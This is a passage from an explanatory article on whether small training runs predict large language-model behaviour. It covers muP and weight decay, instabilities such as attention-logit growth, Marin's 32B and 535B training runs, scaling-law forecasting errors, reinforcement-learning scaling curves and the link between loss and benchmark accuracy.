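The argument that an update changes an activation by r × n assumes the update lines up with the inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested this assumption in language models with widths up to 2,048 and found it holds only briefly at the start of training.

But each update combines the gradients from a whole batch of tokens. Kosson and colleagues used about a million tokens per batch, hundreds of times the width of the model. Early in training, the gradients from different tokens point in similar directions. Later they diverge, and the update no longer lines up especially well with any one input. The extra effect of width then disappears, so a wide model's weights should change by the same proportion at each step as a narrow one's. Reducing the learning rate as muP requires would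 make the wide model's steps too small.

In practice, muP still works because of how people combine it with weight decay. In the common software library PyTorch, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction r × λ, the learning rate times the weight decay setting, so lowering the learning rate also weakens the decay. Several groups had found that learning rates carry over well only if λ rises to compensate. For a model 16 times wider, dividing r by 16 and multiplying λ by 16 keeps their product the same. Kosson and colleagues explain that this helps because, later in training, the weights settle at a size proportional to √(r/λ), while each update has a size proportional to r. The relative change per step is therefore proportional to √(r × λ), which is the same for both models. After the early phase, the adjusted decay thus cancels muP's reduction of the learning rate.

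On this account, muP helps mainly by making the start of training gentler. Kosson and colleagues tried to replace it by raising the learning rate more gradually at first. The usual linear increase didn't work, even when it lasted for half the run. An exponential increase transferred learning rates from small models to large ones about as well as muP did, but it needed some tuning and was less stable at high learning rates.

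Kosson and colleagues still call muP a perfectly valid and practical method when combined with the right weight decay, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues' rules already include that adjustment. But short runs alone are not a reliable test of muP. With PyTorch's default weight decay, the learning rate carried over poorly in longer runs, a problem that short runs might never reveal.

Other parts of muP may be unnecessary. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that scaling only the learning rate kept its best value steady as models grew, and that adding the rules for the output and attention layers didn't measurably improve results at their largest size. Changing the attention divisor from √d to *d* helped slightly in the smallest model but hurt slightly in the largest. Lourie and colleagues think many methods work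 reasonably well simply because larger models are less sensitive to their settings, which makes it hard to know how much any one rule helps. But lower sensitivity can't explain everything, since Yang and colleagues' translation and BERT models diverged without muP.

These findings all concern Adam and AdamW. Kosson and colleagues expect newer optimizers such as Muon, which adjust a whole matrix of weights at once, to behave differently and perhaps make muP unnecessary. Some large open models already use Muon or a variant of it, so findings from experiments with AdamW may not apply to them.

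### What companies have disclosed

Developers of open models have disclosed some of their methods for scaling hyperparameters. Kosson and colleagues list Cerebras, Falcon, Cohere and the makers of MiniCPM among those who have used some version of muP. Bergsma and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 team reported studying how the best learning rate and batch size change with model size and data, but gave no details.

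The evidence about closed models is indirect. Meta said it used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4. The configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest that the model was trained with muP. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a muP paper that OpenAI employees co-wrote, but a citation is weak evidence of use. MetaP's name and Grok-2's configuration files provide little evidence of how well the methods worked.

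Companies have adopted the rules, which suggests they are good enough to use in expensive runs. Adoption is weaker evidence that the resulting settings are close to the best ones, since a company has little reason to train the same giant model several times to find out. The largest published controlled tests are still in the low billions of parameters. Bergsma and colleagues' 3.3B-parameter run took an estimated 2×10²¹ FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 250,000 times as much.

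### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

Even with a good learning rate, a large run can fail in ways that smaller runs with the same recipe did not. Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspected that small models had the same weaknesses but showed them only at higher learning rates. They trained transformers of different sizes with learning rates from 3×10⁻⁴ up to 3×10⁻¹, which is far higher than normal, and reproduced two failures that other teams had reported in large models.

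One instability begins in the attention layers. If queries and keys both grow during training, the attention scores grow even faster, and eventually each token attends to only one other token. Other researchers had run into this collapse while training a 22-billion-parameter vision model and had fixed it by normalizing queries and keys (QK-Norm). Wortsman and colleagues saw the same growth and collapse in much smaller models at high learning rates, and QK-Norm fixed it there too. With QK-Norm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3.

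The other failure happens at the output, usually late in training. The raw scores that the model turns into probabilities can all drift to very negative values without changing the probabilities much, until training breaks down. This happened in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1. Wortsman and colleagues found that z-loss, a small penalty on the drift that is used in large models, also worked in small ones.

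Their most useful result for transfer is that, without QK-Norm, the highest learning rate at which a model still trains fell as models grew. So a learning rate can be safe in a small model and too high in a larger one, even if it is still the best value until training fails. They confirmed that muP, which kept the best learning rate steady, did not remove the need for QK-Norm at high learning rates.

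Suppose, for illustration, that the best learning rate is always 10⁻³ and that the highest stable learning rate is 10⁻¹ at 10 million parameters, 3×10⁻² at 100 million and 10⁻² at 1 billion. Training at 10⁻³ would be stable at all three sizes, so a researcher who tried only that setting would see no sign of a problem. Searching for the stability limit as well would show it falling about threefold with every tenfold increase in size, which suggests that training at 10⁻³ would become unstable at around 100 billion parameters. The search takes a few extra runs at each size, and these need little compute because the models are small.

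Wortsman and colleagues measured how the largest attention scores grew with model size and extrapolated to predict that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 10⁻². They then trained the model, and it became unstable as predicted. They also looked for problems that nobody had reported yet and found that gradients shrink as models grow, so the default value of Adam's ε eventually becomes too large and makes the updates too small.

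One limit of these experiments is that the two main failures were already known from large runs, so the researchers knew what to look for and which remedies to try. Another is that they studied only runs that slowly diverged, not sudden loss spikes. Small models can produce spikes too. Bergsma and colleagues saw them in a 610-million-parameter model above a certain learning rate, and training never recovered. Wortsman and colleagues also found that models became more sensitive to the learning rate as they grew. This seems to contradict Lourie and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the loss over a fixed range that included extremely high learning rates, and large models fail at more of those.

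### Marin's 32-billion-parameter run

Marin, an open lab that publishes its training runs while they are in progress, has documented a failure unusually well. In 2025, it trained a 32-billion-parameter language model using largely the same recipe as its earlier 8B model. Marin had copied the 8B model's design from Llama 3.1, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, while the 32B model had 64 layers and a width of 5,120. Neither used QK-Norm. The 8B run and a trial at 70B had both been stable.

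Marin's 32B run had many more loss spikes than its 8B run from early on, but the loss always recovered quickly. When Marin asked other researchers for advice, some thought the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes were probably harmless. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the spikes became persistent at around 70,000 steps, after more than two trillion tokens.

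The team first tried to limit the damage from individual steps by capping gradients more tightly, then capping unusually large updates, and finally skipping those updates. The spikes became milder but didn't stop. By step 80,000, they were unavoidable, and the team tried to rescue the model without changing its design. Rebuilding the optimizer's internal state kept training stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. Switching to Muon delayed them slightly, but then the loss began to climb. The team admits it had no time to tune Muon properly.

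It then added QK-Norm to the attention layers and continued from the weights saved at step 80,000. The loss jumped at first because the model had been trained without the extra normalization, but it recovered after about 10 billion tokens, out of 6.4 trillion in the whole run. The spikes did not come back.

The lab knew about QK-Norm before it began, but writes that "we had some hubris from our 8B experience". Two years earlier, Wortsman and colleagues had shown in much smaller models that QK-Norm allows a far wider range of learning rates. Small experiments had already produced the remedy, but the team was misled by a small run that went well, because a successful run at one learning rate doesn't show how close that rate is to the highest stable rate.

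Depth may have contributed to the 32B model's instability. Wortsman and colleagues found that adding layers raises sensitivity to the learning rate faster than adding width, and the 32B model had twice as many layers as the 8B one. But the 70B trial was stable without QK-Norm, and the Marin team notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, so the right learning rate and other settings might have been enough. The length of the run probably mattered too, since the worst spikes came so late. If the 70B trial was short, it could have ended before spikes appeared. Growing attention scores may have caused Marin's spikes, since QK-Norm stopped them, but this is unproven.

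Near step 190,000 of Marin's run, the training loss jumped and stayed high. A researcher watching only that loss could easily have blamed the model, but the loss on held-out text hardly moved. The team traced the jump to its method of shuffling the training data, which could place long stretches of similar text together. They went back to step 160,000, changed the shuffling method and cleaned up some of the data, and the jump did not recur.

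### Runs that stayed stable

Other developers have trained larger models without such trouble. *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability*, a 2026 paper, collects several developers' reports. The team behind GLM-130B, an early open model with 130 billion parameters, described unexpected spikes and divergence, but DeepSeek reported no unrecoverable spikes in training DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot AI reported no spikes in training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, after combining Muon with a method that limits the size of queries and keys.

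The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's three mixture-of-experts models, which have 6, 26 and 400 billion parameters, of which 1, 3 and 13 billion are active for each token. All three used Muon and extra normalization layers scaled to the model's depth, and none had a loss spike while training on 10 to 17 trillion tokens. A company that tests its methods on progressively larger models hopes to see this stability at each size.

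Arcee's success is weaker evidence of which stabilizing feature matters than Marin's failure. The Marin team changed one part of a failing model, and the spikes stopped. Arcee's models combined several stabilizing features from the start, so their success can't show which of them the 400B model needed, or whether it would have trained without them.

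## Predicting a large model's loss from small runs

If a training recipe is stable at every size and its settings carry over, a developer can try to forecast a large model's loss before paying to train it, by fitting a scaling law to smaller runs. Some published forecasts have been remarkably accurate, but one of the first laws developers relied on led them to build models that were too large for their training data for about two years. Even an accurate forecast may not be precise enough to show which of two recipes will perform better at frontier scale.

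### How to make a forecast

Lourie and colleagues used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of models up to eight times larger. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose several model sizes and a rule for the model's shape at each. Their smallest model has 2 layers and a width of 64, and their largest has 16 layers and a width of 1,024. They advise using a few widely spaced sizes instead of many close together.
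2. Tune each size separately. They drew settings at random from wide ranges (the learning rate could fall anywhere between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹) and trained a model with each draw.
3. Fit the formula. For every combination of model size and number of training tokens, they took the best loss they had found. A computer then searched for the values of *e*, *a*, *b*, *i* and *k* that came closest to all of these losses.
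4. Extrapolate, by putting the larger model's parameters and tokens into the fitted formula.
5. Check the prediction against sizes left out of the fit. They used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to make decisions about their method, and kept 268 million for a final test.

The researchers saved compute by reusing one long run of each configuration to get results for eight token budgets. They saved the model at eight points during the run, then trained briefly from each checkpoint with a falling learning rate, as if the run had been planned to end there. Each set of eight results took 2.1 times as much compute as the long run alone, compared with 5.6 times for eight separate runs.

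A developer also has to decide how to divide compute between parameters and tokens. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) lists three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used for this in 2022. First, they trained models of fixed sizes on different amounts of text. Second, they fixed the compute and varied the model size. This gives a U-shaped loss curve, because a model that is too small can't fit the text well and one that is too large is trained on too little of it. Third, they fitted the whole formula to all their runs.

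### OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4

The best-known success is GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on the model that it had predicted the final loss on internal code excluded from the training data by extrapolating from models trained with 10,000 times less compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from a subset of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The often-quoted factor of a thousand refers to this programming test.

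Outsiders couldn't check either prediction, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret. OpenAI had also worked hard to make its training methods behave predictably across sizes, so the result shows what is possible with a well-prepared recipe. An arbitrary new idea added to that recipe might not scale as smoothly.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most additional compute should go into making the model larger. They estimated that parameters should grow as compute to the power 0.73, and training tokens as compute to the power 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind later found that both should grow as the square root of compute, a rule named after Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it. For a thousand times more compute, the Kaplan rule gives 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the tokens, while the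 Chinchilla rule gives 32 times as much of each.

Developers who followed the older rule trained models that were too large for the amount of training text. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same training compute, because it was trained on more than four times as much text.

According to Lourie and colleagues, Pearce and Song (2024) found that small models caused much of the disagreement, and Porian and colleagues (2024) traced it to choices of method, including how researchers counted parameters, how long they spent raising the learning rate at the start (the warm-up), and whether they retuned hyperparameters at each size. A warm-up of 3,000 steps, for example, takes up half of a 6,000-step run but only 1% of a 300,000-step run, so it makes the shortest runs look worse than they need to.

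How parameters are counted can have a large effect. A language model usually has two big tables with a row for every token in its vocabulary, one for reading text and one for writing it. Kaplan's group left these tables out of the parameter count, while Hoffmann's included them. In the smallest model on Lourie and colleagues' ladder, the two tables hold about 6.5 million weights and everything else holds 0.1 million. In the largest, the tables hold 103 million and everything else 202 million. The largest model is therefore 2,000 times the size of the smallest if the tables are left out, but only 46 times if they are included.

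The loss improves by the same amount either way, so a researcher who leaves out the tables will think that each tenfold increase in parameters achieves only about half as much. Suppose the true exponents *i* and *k* are both 0.3. Over this range of sizes, the count without tables would give an *i* of about 0.15. The best number of parameters grows as

p ∝ c^(k/(i+k))

which gives a power of 0.5 with the true exponents but 0.66 with the distorted one. That is most of the way to Kaplan's 0.73. (This is only an illustration, since Kaplan's group trained different models.) The distortion fades as models grow, because the tables grow in proportion to the width while the other weights grow at least with its square.

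Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable scaling law from each. This is consistent with the explanation above, because a formula with five adjustable constants can fit the same losses well under several counts and still imply different ways to divide the compute.

A held-out test on a slightly larger model might not have caught the mistake. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules are about equally efficient in the range Kaplan's group tested and diverge only at larger scales. They estimate that across much of the compute range in use today, following the wrong rule took less than ten times the compute needed. The waste is small compared with the total growth in compute, but much larger than the gain from most architecture changes.

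### How much tuning a small model needs

Other researchers had concluded from this episode, and from later failures to reproduce published laws, that models below about 100 million parameters are unreliable for fitting scaling laws. Lourie and colleagues attribute the failures to poor tuning instead. They trained about 3,500 configurations at four sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters, then fitted laws to subsets of these runs to see what a researcher who tuned less would have found.

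| Configurations per size | Quality of the scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | No law visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | Accurate |

The smallest models needed so many configurations because few of their settings worked well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding such a configuration at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger one. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%.

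These odds are for coming within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, a loose standard that makes 16 tries look almost sufficient. At roughly four characters per token, that is a difference of almost 0.3 in the per-token loss used elsewhere. SwiGLU, one of the most successful changes in the Google re-test, lowered the loss by only 0.055 at the early checkpoint. A search that stops 0.3 short of the best loss is useless for measuring gains this small.

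Lourie and colleagues also estimate how many hyperparameters effectively matter at each model size, and find that the number falls to one as models grow. In their analysis, the gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of random tries and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many tries when γ = 4, but only 1.4 times as many when γ = 1.

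Other improvements to the method helped once the tuning was good enough. Choosing the best settings separately for each token budget halved the squared error of the prediction at 268 million parameters. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the error by 98%. The law was recognizable even without these refinements, but not with only four configurations per size.

They reduced the search to 64 configurations at 268 million parameters, relying on larger models being easier to tune. They also kept the random seeds fixed, so they did not measure how much of the remaining error was noise. They extrapolated over a modest range. Their largest model used 64 times as much compute as the largest one in the fit, while Grok 4 used about 36 million times as much as their largest model.

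### How errors grow with distance

The further a scaling law is extrapolated, the larger the relative error in predicted loss that results from a small error in the exponent. Suppose a researcher estimates an exponent of 0.10, give or take 0.01. Over a million-fold increase in compute, the reducible loss should fall to 10^(−0.6), or about 25%, of its starting value. If the true exponent is 0.09, 29% remains, and if it is 0.11, 22%.

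A company that expected 25% and got 29% would need 4.6 times as much compute to make up the difference. In general, for an extrapolation over a factor *x* in compute, this multiple is x^(0.01/0.09).

| Increase in compute | Reducible loss left (exponent 0.10) | Range (0.11 to 0.09) | Extra compute needed if the exponent is 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64× | 66% | 63–69% | 1.6× |
| 300× | 57% | 53–60% | 1.9× |
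| 10,000× | 40% | 36–44% | 2.8× |
| 1,000,000× | 25% | 22–29% | 4.6× |
| 5,000,000,000× | 11% | 9–13% | 12× |

The last row shows the result of extrapolating from a five-minute run on one H100 to Grok 4, using the lower end of the range given earlier. A researcher working from five-minute runs would be trying to detect 1.2× gains with a forecast that could be wrong by 12×.

Incomplete tuning can easily cause an error of 0.01 in the slope. Lourie and colleagues fitted their curve to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, which span a factor of 64 in compute. If a search finds the best settings for the largest models but leaves the smallest with 4% more reducible loss than necessary, the slope will look about 0.01 too steep, and the forecast for a much larger model will be too optimistic.

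Tuning matters more at some model sizes than others, because an error at either end of the data tilts a fitted line more than an error in the middle. Lourie and colleagues use this to derive a formula for dividing a compute budget among sizes. The formula puts many runs at the smallest size, where each run takes little compute, and allows larger errors near the middle. They have not yet tested it in an experiment.

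The irreducible error is harder to estimate than the slope because small models have losses far above it. The table compares two laws with the same loss and slope at the smallest compute budget. One has an irreducible error of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.10, and the other has an irreducible error of 1.0 and an exponent of 0.08.

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Loss if the irreducible error is 1.5 | Loss if it is 1.0 |
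|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 2.76 | 2.73 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

At ten times the compute, the laws differ by 0.009, less than twice the variation between seeds that Narang and colleagues measured. At a million times the compute, they differ by 0.17, which is larger than the effect of most published architecture changes.

Lourie and colleagues made several independent estimates of the same scaling law, each from 128 runs at each of their four smallest model sizes. The estimates agreed near the sizes they were fitted to but diverged at larger ones, and their values for the irreducible error varied widely. The researchers conclude that an estimate becomes reliable only when the loss starts to level off, a point small models never reach.

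The formula itself can be wrong outside the conditions under which it was fitted. For a fixed amount of training text, adding parameters always lowers the predicted loss, but a real network with far more parameters than the text supports can overfit, which raises its loss on held-out text. The formula also has no term for loss spikes, so Marin could not have predicted the instability in its 32B run from its fitted curves.

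### Would small runs have settled the normalization question?

Researchers took nearly three years to agree that normalization layers should go before each block's computation (pre-norm) rather than after it (post-norm). An influential 2019 study still preferred post-norm for translation with plentiful data. Lourie and colleagues tried to reach the conclusion that pre-norm is better using only small models. They trained 511 post-norm configurations at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million, along with 128 pre-norm configurations at each size. By their estimate, all these runs together cost about as much as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters.

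They ran several checks before comparing the laws. When a random search gets close to the best settings, the best scores follow a characteristic distribution, so they used this to judge whether they had searched enough. Pre-norm scores matched the distribution readily, while post-norm scores matched only among the very best runs. Larger pre-norm models were clearly easier to tune than smaller ones. Larger post-norm models were only slightly easier, and many of their runs still clustered around a worse loss. Models with equal loss did about equally well on a few benchmarks regardless of design, so loss was a fair basis for comparison here. A law fitted to the two smaller sizes predicted the 134M results very well for pre-norm models and reasonably well for post-norm models.

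Pre-norm scaled better than post-norm at sizes close to those Lourie and colleagues tested, but their extrapolations to larger sizes depended on what they assumed about irreducible error. When they let each design have its own irreducible error, post-norm overtook pre-norm at some size beyond those tested. When they assumed the same irreducible error for both, pre-norm stayed ahead.

There is a good argument for fitting one limiting loss to both designs. They were trained on the same text, so any reasonable network should reach the same loss with unlimited parameters and data. Gundlach and colleagues relied on the same idea when they subtracted 1.9 from the losses of both transformers and LSTMs. But the fitted value also absorbs the formula's errors, which may differ between the two designs.

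Incomplete tuning may explain why post-norm appeared better at large scale. Post-norm was harder to tune, and Lourie and colleagues think its scaling law would improve with more tuning. If the smallest post-norm models were further above their best achievable loss than the larger ones, the fitted curve would be too steep.

The researchers chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune, scaled better where they had data, and still did better under the shared fit. This seems like the right way to weigh the evidence, but they already knew the accepted answer. A team in 2018 would have had the same two conflicting extrapolations without knowing which to trust. It would still have had good reason to prefer pre-norm, because a design that is hard to tune at 134 million parameters is risky for a run a company can afford only once.

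### Forecasts published before the result

Companies usually reveal a successful forecast after the run, so outsiders cannot tell how many other forecasts failed. Marin has started publishing its forecasts before the run. Its Delphi project trained a series of models with between 3×10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the project used the smaller models to forecast the loss of the largest, which has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens. The forecast used 1/300 as much compute as the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

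To find the best balance of model size and training tokens for each amount of compute, Marin trained models of different sizes with the same compute, including some that were badly balanced. The model in Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* saw about one token per parameter, compared with 25 for the largest Delphi model. At 25 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model with about 1.4 billion parameters. Marin set the learning rate at each size with a version of the rules from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, so the larger model did not need its own learning-rate search.

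Delphi's smallest runs used about 14 times as much compute as the largest runs in Lourie and colleagues' fit, and would take between two and a half and six hours on one H100. Marin's success therefore doesn't show that five-minute runs would have forecast the loss equally well.

Marin then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported in May that the team had predicted a loss of 2.252 before launch. The finished model's loss was slightly lower. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts the prediction error at under 1%.

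A 1% error is impressive for a forecast of a single run, but it can hide a useful improvement. If the irreducible error is 1.5 and the scaling exponent is 0.15, a 1% error at a loss of 2.252 is 3% of the reducible part, which is equivalent to about 1.2 times the compute. According to Amodei, frontier companies regularly find improvements of that size. A 0.2% error would be equivalent to about 1.04 times the compute, so forecasts that accurate for both methods could detect such an improvement.

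Errors that affect two similar recipes equally would cancel in a comparison, so a researcher may be able to rank the recipes more accurately than forecast the loss of either one. The errors won't cancel if a new design changes how loss falls with scale. Marin has shown that it can forecast the loss of its own recipe. To show that it can pick the better of two recipes, it would need to forecast the loss of both and then train both at large scale.

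Marin's largest test is a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, trained on 18 trillion tokens. That comes to about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP, 25 times as much as the largest Delphi model and about 1/200 as much as Grok 4. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reported that the team had publicly predicted the model's final loss on Paloma, a benchmark covering many kinds of text. About two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was going "almost boringly well" and matching the team's predictions.

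Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) shows that the team changed the data mix during the run and lengthened the sequences the model processed from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Either change can move the training loss for reasons unrelated to scale. A score on a fixed benchmark is a better target for a forecast, although changing the training data can move that too. The prediction and the training records are public, so outsiders can check this forecast, which they could never do for GPT-4.

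A scaling law fitted on one dataset is harder to apply to another, because some text is more predictable than other text. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) partly addresses this by pairing models that have the same size and number of training tokens but were trained on different datasets, then fitting a curve that converts one loss into the other. A researcher with a full set of runs on one dataset can use the curve to estimate the loss on another. The curves extrapolated well to models with 3.3 billion parameters, which used 20 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

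### Can developers forecast reinforcement learning too?

These laws describe pretraining, where the loss gives a smooth measure of progress. Reinforcement learning instead aims to raise the rate at which a model succeeds at tasks. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a comparable law. They fitted success rates to an S-shaped curve:

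R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling it approaches, M is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how sharply the rate rises. Fitting the curve to the earlier part of a run produced a forecast for the rest. With a recipe designed to scale predictably, one run followed its forecast up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

This is a forecast for training the same model for longer, which is easier than predicting how a much larger model would respond. The ceiling is also hard to estimate from early results, like the irreducible error in pretraining. Suppose two methods both have B = 1. One can raise the success rate by at most 30 percentage points and gets halfway there after 7,000 GPU-hours, while the other can raise it by at most 40 points and gets halfway after 10,000.

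| GPU-hours | Gain with the lower ceiling (points) | Gain with the higher ceiling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 2,000 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 4,000 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 28.0 | 36.4 |

After 1,000 GPU-hours, the method that is worse in the long run is slightly ahead. Even at 4,000, the gap is only half a point, which evaluation noise could easily hide. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to a recipe mainly affect how fast the model improves, while others change the best performance it can reach. A short comparison is more useful for changes that affect speed.

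Using a much smaller model would save more compute than shortening the run, but if that model almost never succeeds at the task, there is no curve to extrapolate.

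## From loss to capabilities, and choosing training data with small models

Marin's forecasts came within 1% of a model's final loss, but loss measures only how well a model predicts text. People want models that can answer questions, write code and solve problems. Ranking methods by their loss in small runs is therefore useful only if a lower loss also brings better capabilities.

Lourie and colleagues rely on this link to argue that small experiments are enough. They reason that if a new method reaches every loss with less compute than the old one, it also reaches every capability with less compute, even if nobody can predict which capabilities come with which loss. They restrict the argument to models trained on the same data.

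### Models with the same loss

Their main evidence comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who analysed more than 6,000 saved versions of language models. For each one, they measured the loss on ordinary held-out text and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. As a model trains, both losses fall, and the points trace a curve that fits the formula

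L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where the two E terms are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. They then changed one part of the recipe at a time, retrained, and checked whether the new models fell on the same curve.

Changing the model's size, context length or learning rate barely moved the curve. Switching the architecture between Llama, a standard transformer, and Mamba, which updates a running memory as it reads instead of using attention, also made little difference for the most part. Changing the training data moved the curve much further. The table shows models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is web text filtered for educational value, C4 is general web text, and The Pile is a mixed collection.

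| Training data | Loss on held-out text from the same source (both models) | Llama's average loss on answers to five benchmarks | Mamba's |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile (without copyrighted text) | 2.75 | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.78 | 4.75 |

The two architectures differ by at most 0.03 on The Pile and C4, and by 0.16 on FineWeb-Edu. More than half of the 0.16 gap comes from one benchmark of easy science questions. Even that gap is far smaller than the 0.6 to 0.8 between models trained on FineWeb-Edu and models trained on The Pile.

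A weakness of this evidence is that Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, not accuracy. In a multiple-choice test, a model picks the option to which it gives the highest probability, so its accuracy also depends on the wrong options. Two models that each give the right answer a probability of 20% have the same loss on it, but if the first gives the best wrong answer 15% and the second gives it 25%, only the first answers correctly. Mamba's loss on a set of hard science questions followed the fitted curve well even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

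*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offers more direct evidence. Models with the same pretraining loss did equally well on 12 tasks, regardless of their size or number of training tokens. But on four of these, including exam questions and grade-school maths, the smaller models scored close to chance, so their agreement there is weak evidence.

There are also known exceptions. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared models of different sizes trained on three kinds of artificially generated text. At equal loss, simple classifiers trained on the larger models' internal representations scored 2.0 to 6.9% better. The smallest gain was on text written by another language model, probably the most realistic of the three kinds. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite other researchers' finding that starting with a shallow model and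 adding layers during training changes how loss translates into accuracy.

### A good loss with bad benchmark scores

The most striking exceptions come from Zhao and colleagues, who trained every model in their re-test on the same data. Two changes to attention produced models with nearly normal losses but very poor benchmark scores. One was sigmoid attention, which weights each earlier token separately. The other was scalable softmax, which multiplies the attention scores by a learned factor that grows with the length of the text.

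| 1.2B model | Loss | Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | 32.2% |
| Scalable softmax | 2.563 | 42.1% |
| Attention residuals | 2.817 | 42.2% |

Zhao and colleagues reported a loss 2.4% above the baseline's for sigmoid attention and 3.0% above it for scalable softmax. Scalable softmax did as badly on the benchmarks as attention residuals, which had a far higher loss. Sigmoid attention had the lowest loss of the three but by far the worst accuracy.

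By a rough calculation, the baseline would reach sigmoid attention's loss with about a third less compute, assuming an irreducible error of 1.5 and a scaling exponent of 0.15, as in the earlier illustration. Zhao and colleagues' 3B baseline used 2.5 times as much compute as the 1.2B one and scored only 1.6 points higher. Based on loss alone, sigmoid attention should therefore lower accuracy by about one point, rather than the 16 observed.

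They think the problem is that these models can't concentrate their attention on a single token. The LAMBADA benchmark tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which often depends on something much earlier in the text. The baseline got 42% right, and the sigmoid model got almost none. Such a failure can have little effect on the average loss. If 1% of tokens need this kind of lookup and the loss on each rises by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.05, which is close to sigmoid attention's actual deficit.

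In a larger 3B model, sigmoid attention scored 31.9% and its deficit grew to 18 points, while scalable softmax diverged. So there is no sign that the failure is limited to very small models, although 3B is still small.

The choice of benchmarks explains only part of the gap. LAMBADA is one of 12 benchmarks, so losing all 42 points on it lowers the average by 3.5. Zhao and colleagues write that sigmoid attention lost 3 to 8 points on each of the others, which would make the average drop between 6 and 11 points, not the reported 16. Their results for scalable softmax are also inconsistent, with drops of 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every benchmark but an average drop of 6.2. Either the averages or the descriptions are wrong, so the size of these exceptions is uncertain.

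A simpler explanation may be text length. Their version of sigmoid attention divides every weight by the length of the text. They trained and measured the loss on sequences of 1,024 tokens, but benchmark questions are usually much shorter. On a 128-token question, the weights could be eight times larger than in training. Scalable softmax also depends on length, though less strongly. If the reported average is right, the sigmoid model scored close to the 30% or so that guessing would achieve on these benchmarks. A score that low looks more like the result of unfamiliar conditions than of slightly worse text prediction. This explanation fails if the test software padded every question to 1,024 tokens. Measuring the loss on short texts would help to test it, but nobody has published that measurement.

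A researcher who replaces part of the attention mechanism shouldn't rely on loss alone. Lourie and colleagues recommend also checking a few benchmarks, as they did for the two normalization placements. This takes far less compute than training, but it only works on tasks that the small model can partly do. If a 4M model already fails LAMBADA with standard attention, testing it on LAMBADA can't show whether a new attention method hurts performance on that task.

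Loss can also miss small improvements. Softpick, the change most likely to be a real gain at 1.2B, lowered the loss by 0.008, which is less than the 0.015 change from retraining the same baseline on different hardware.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

Even if models with equal loss have equal abilities, a developer may not know which abilities a lower loss will bring. The usual approach is to fit a curve such as

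y = a × e^(c × L) + b

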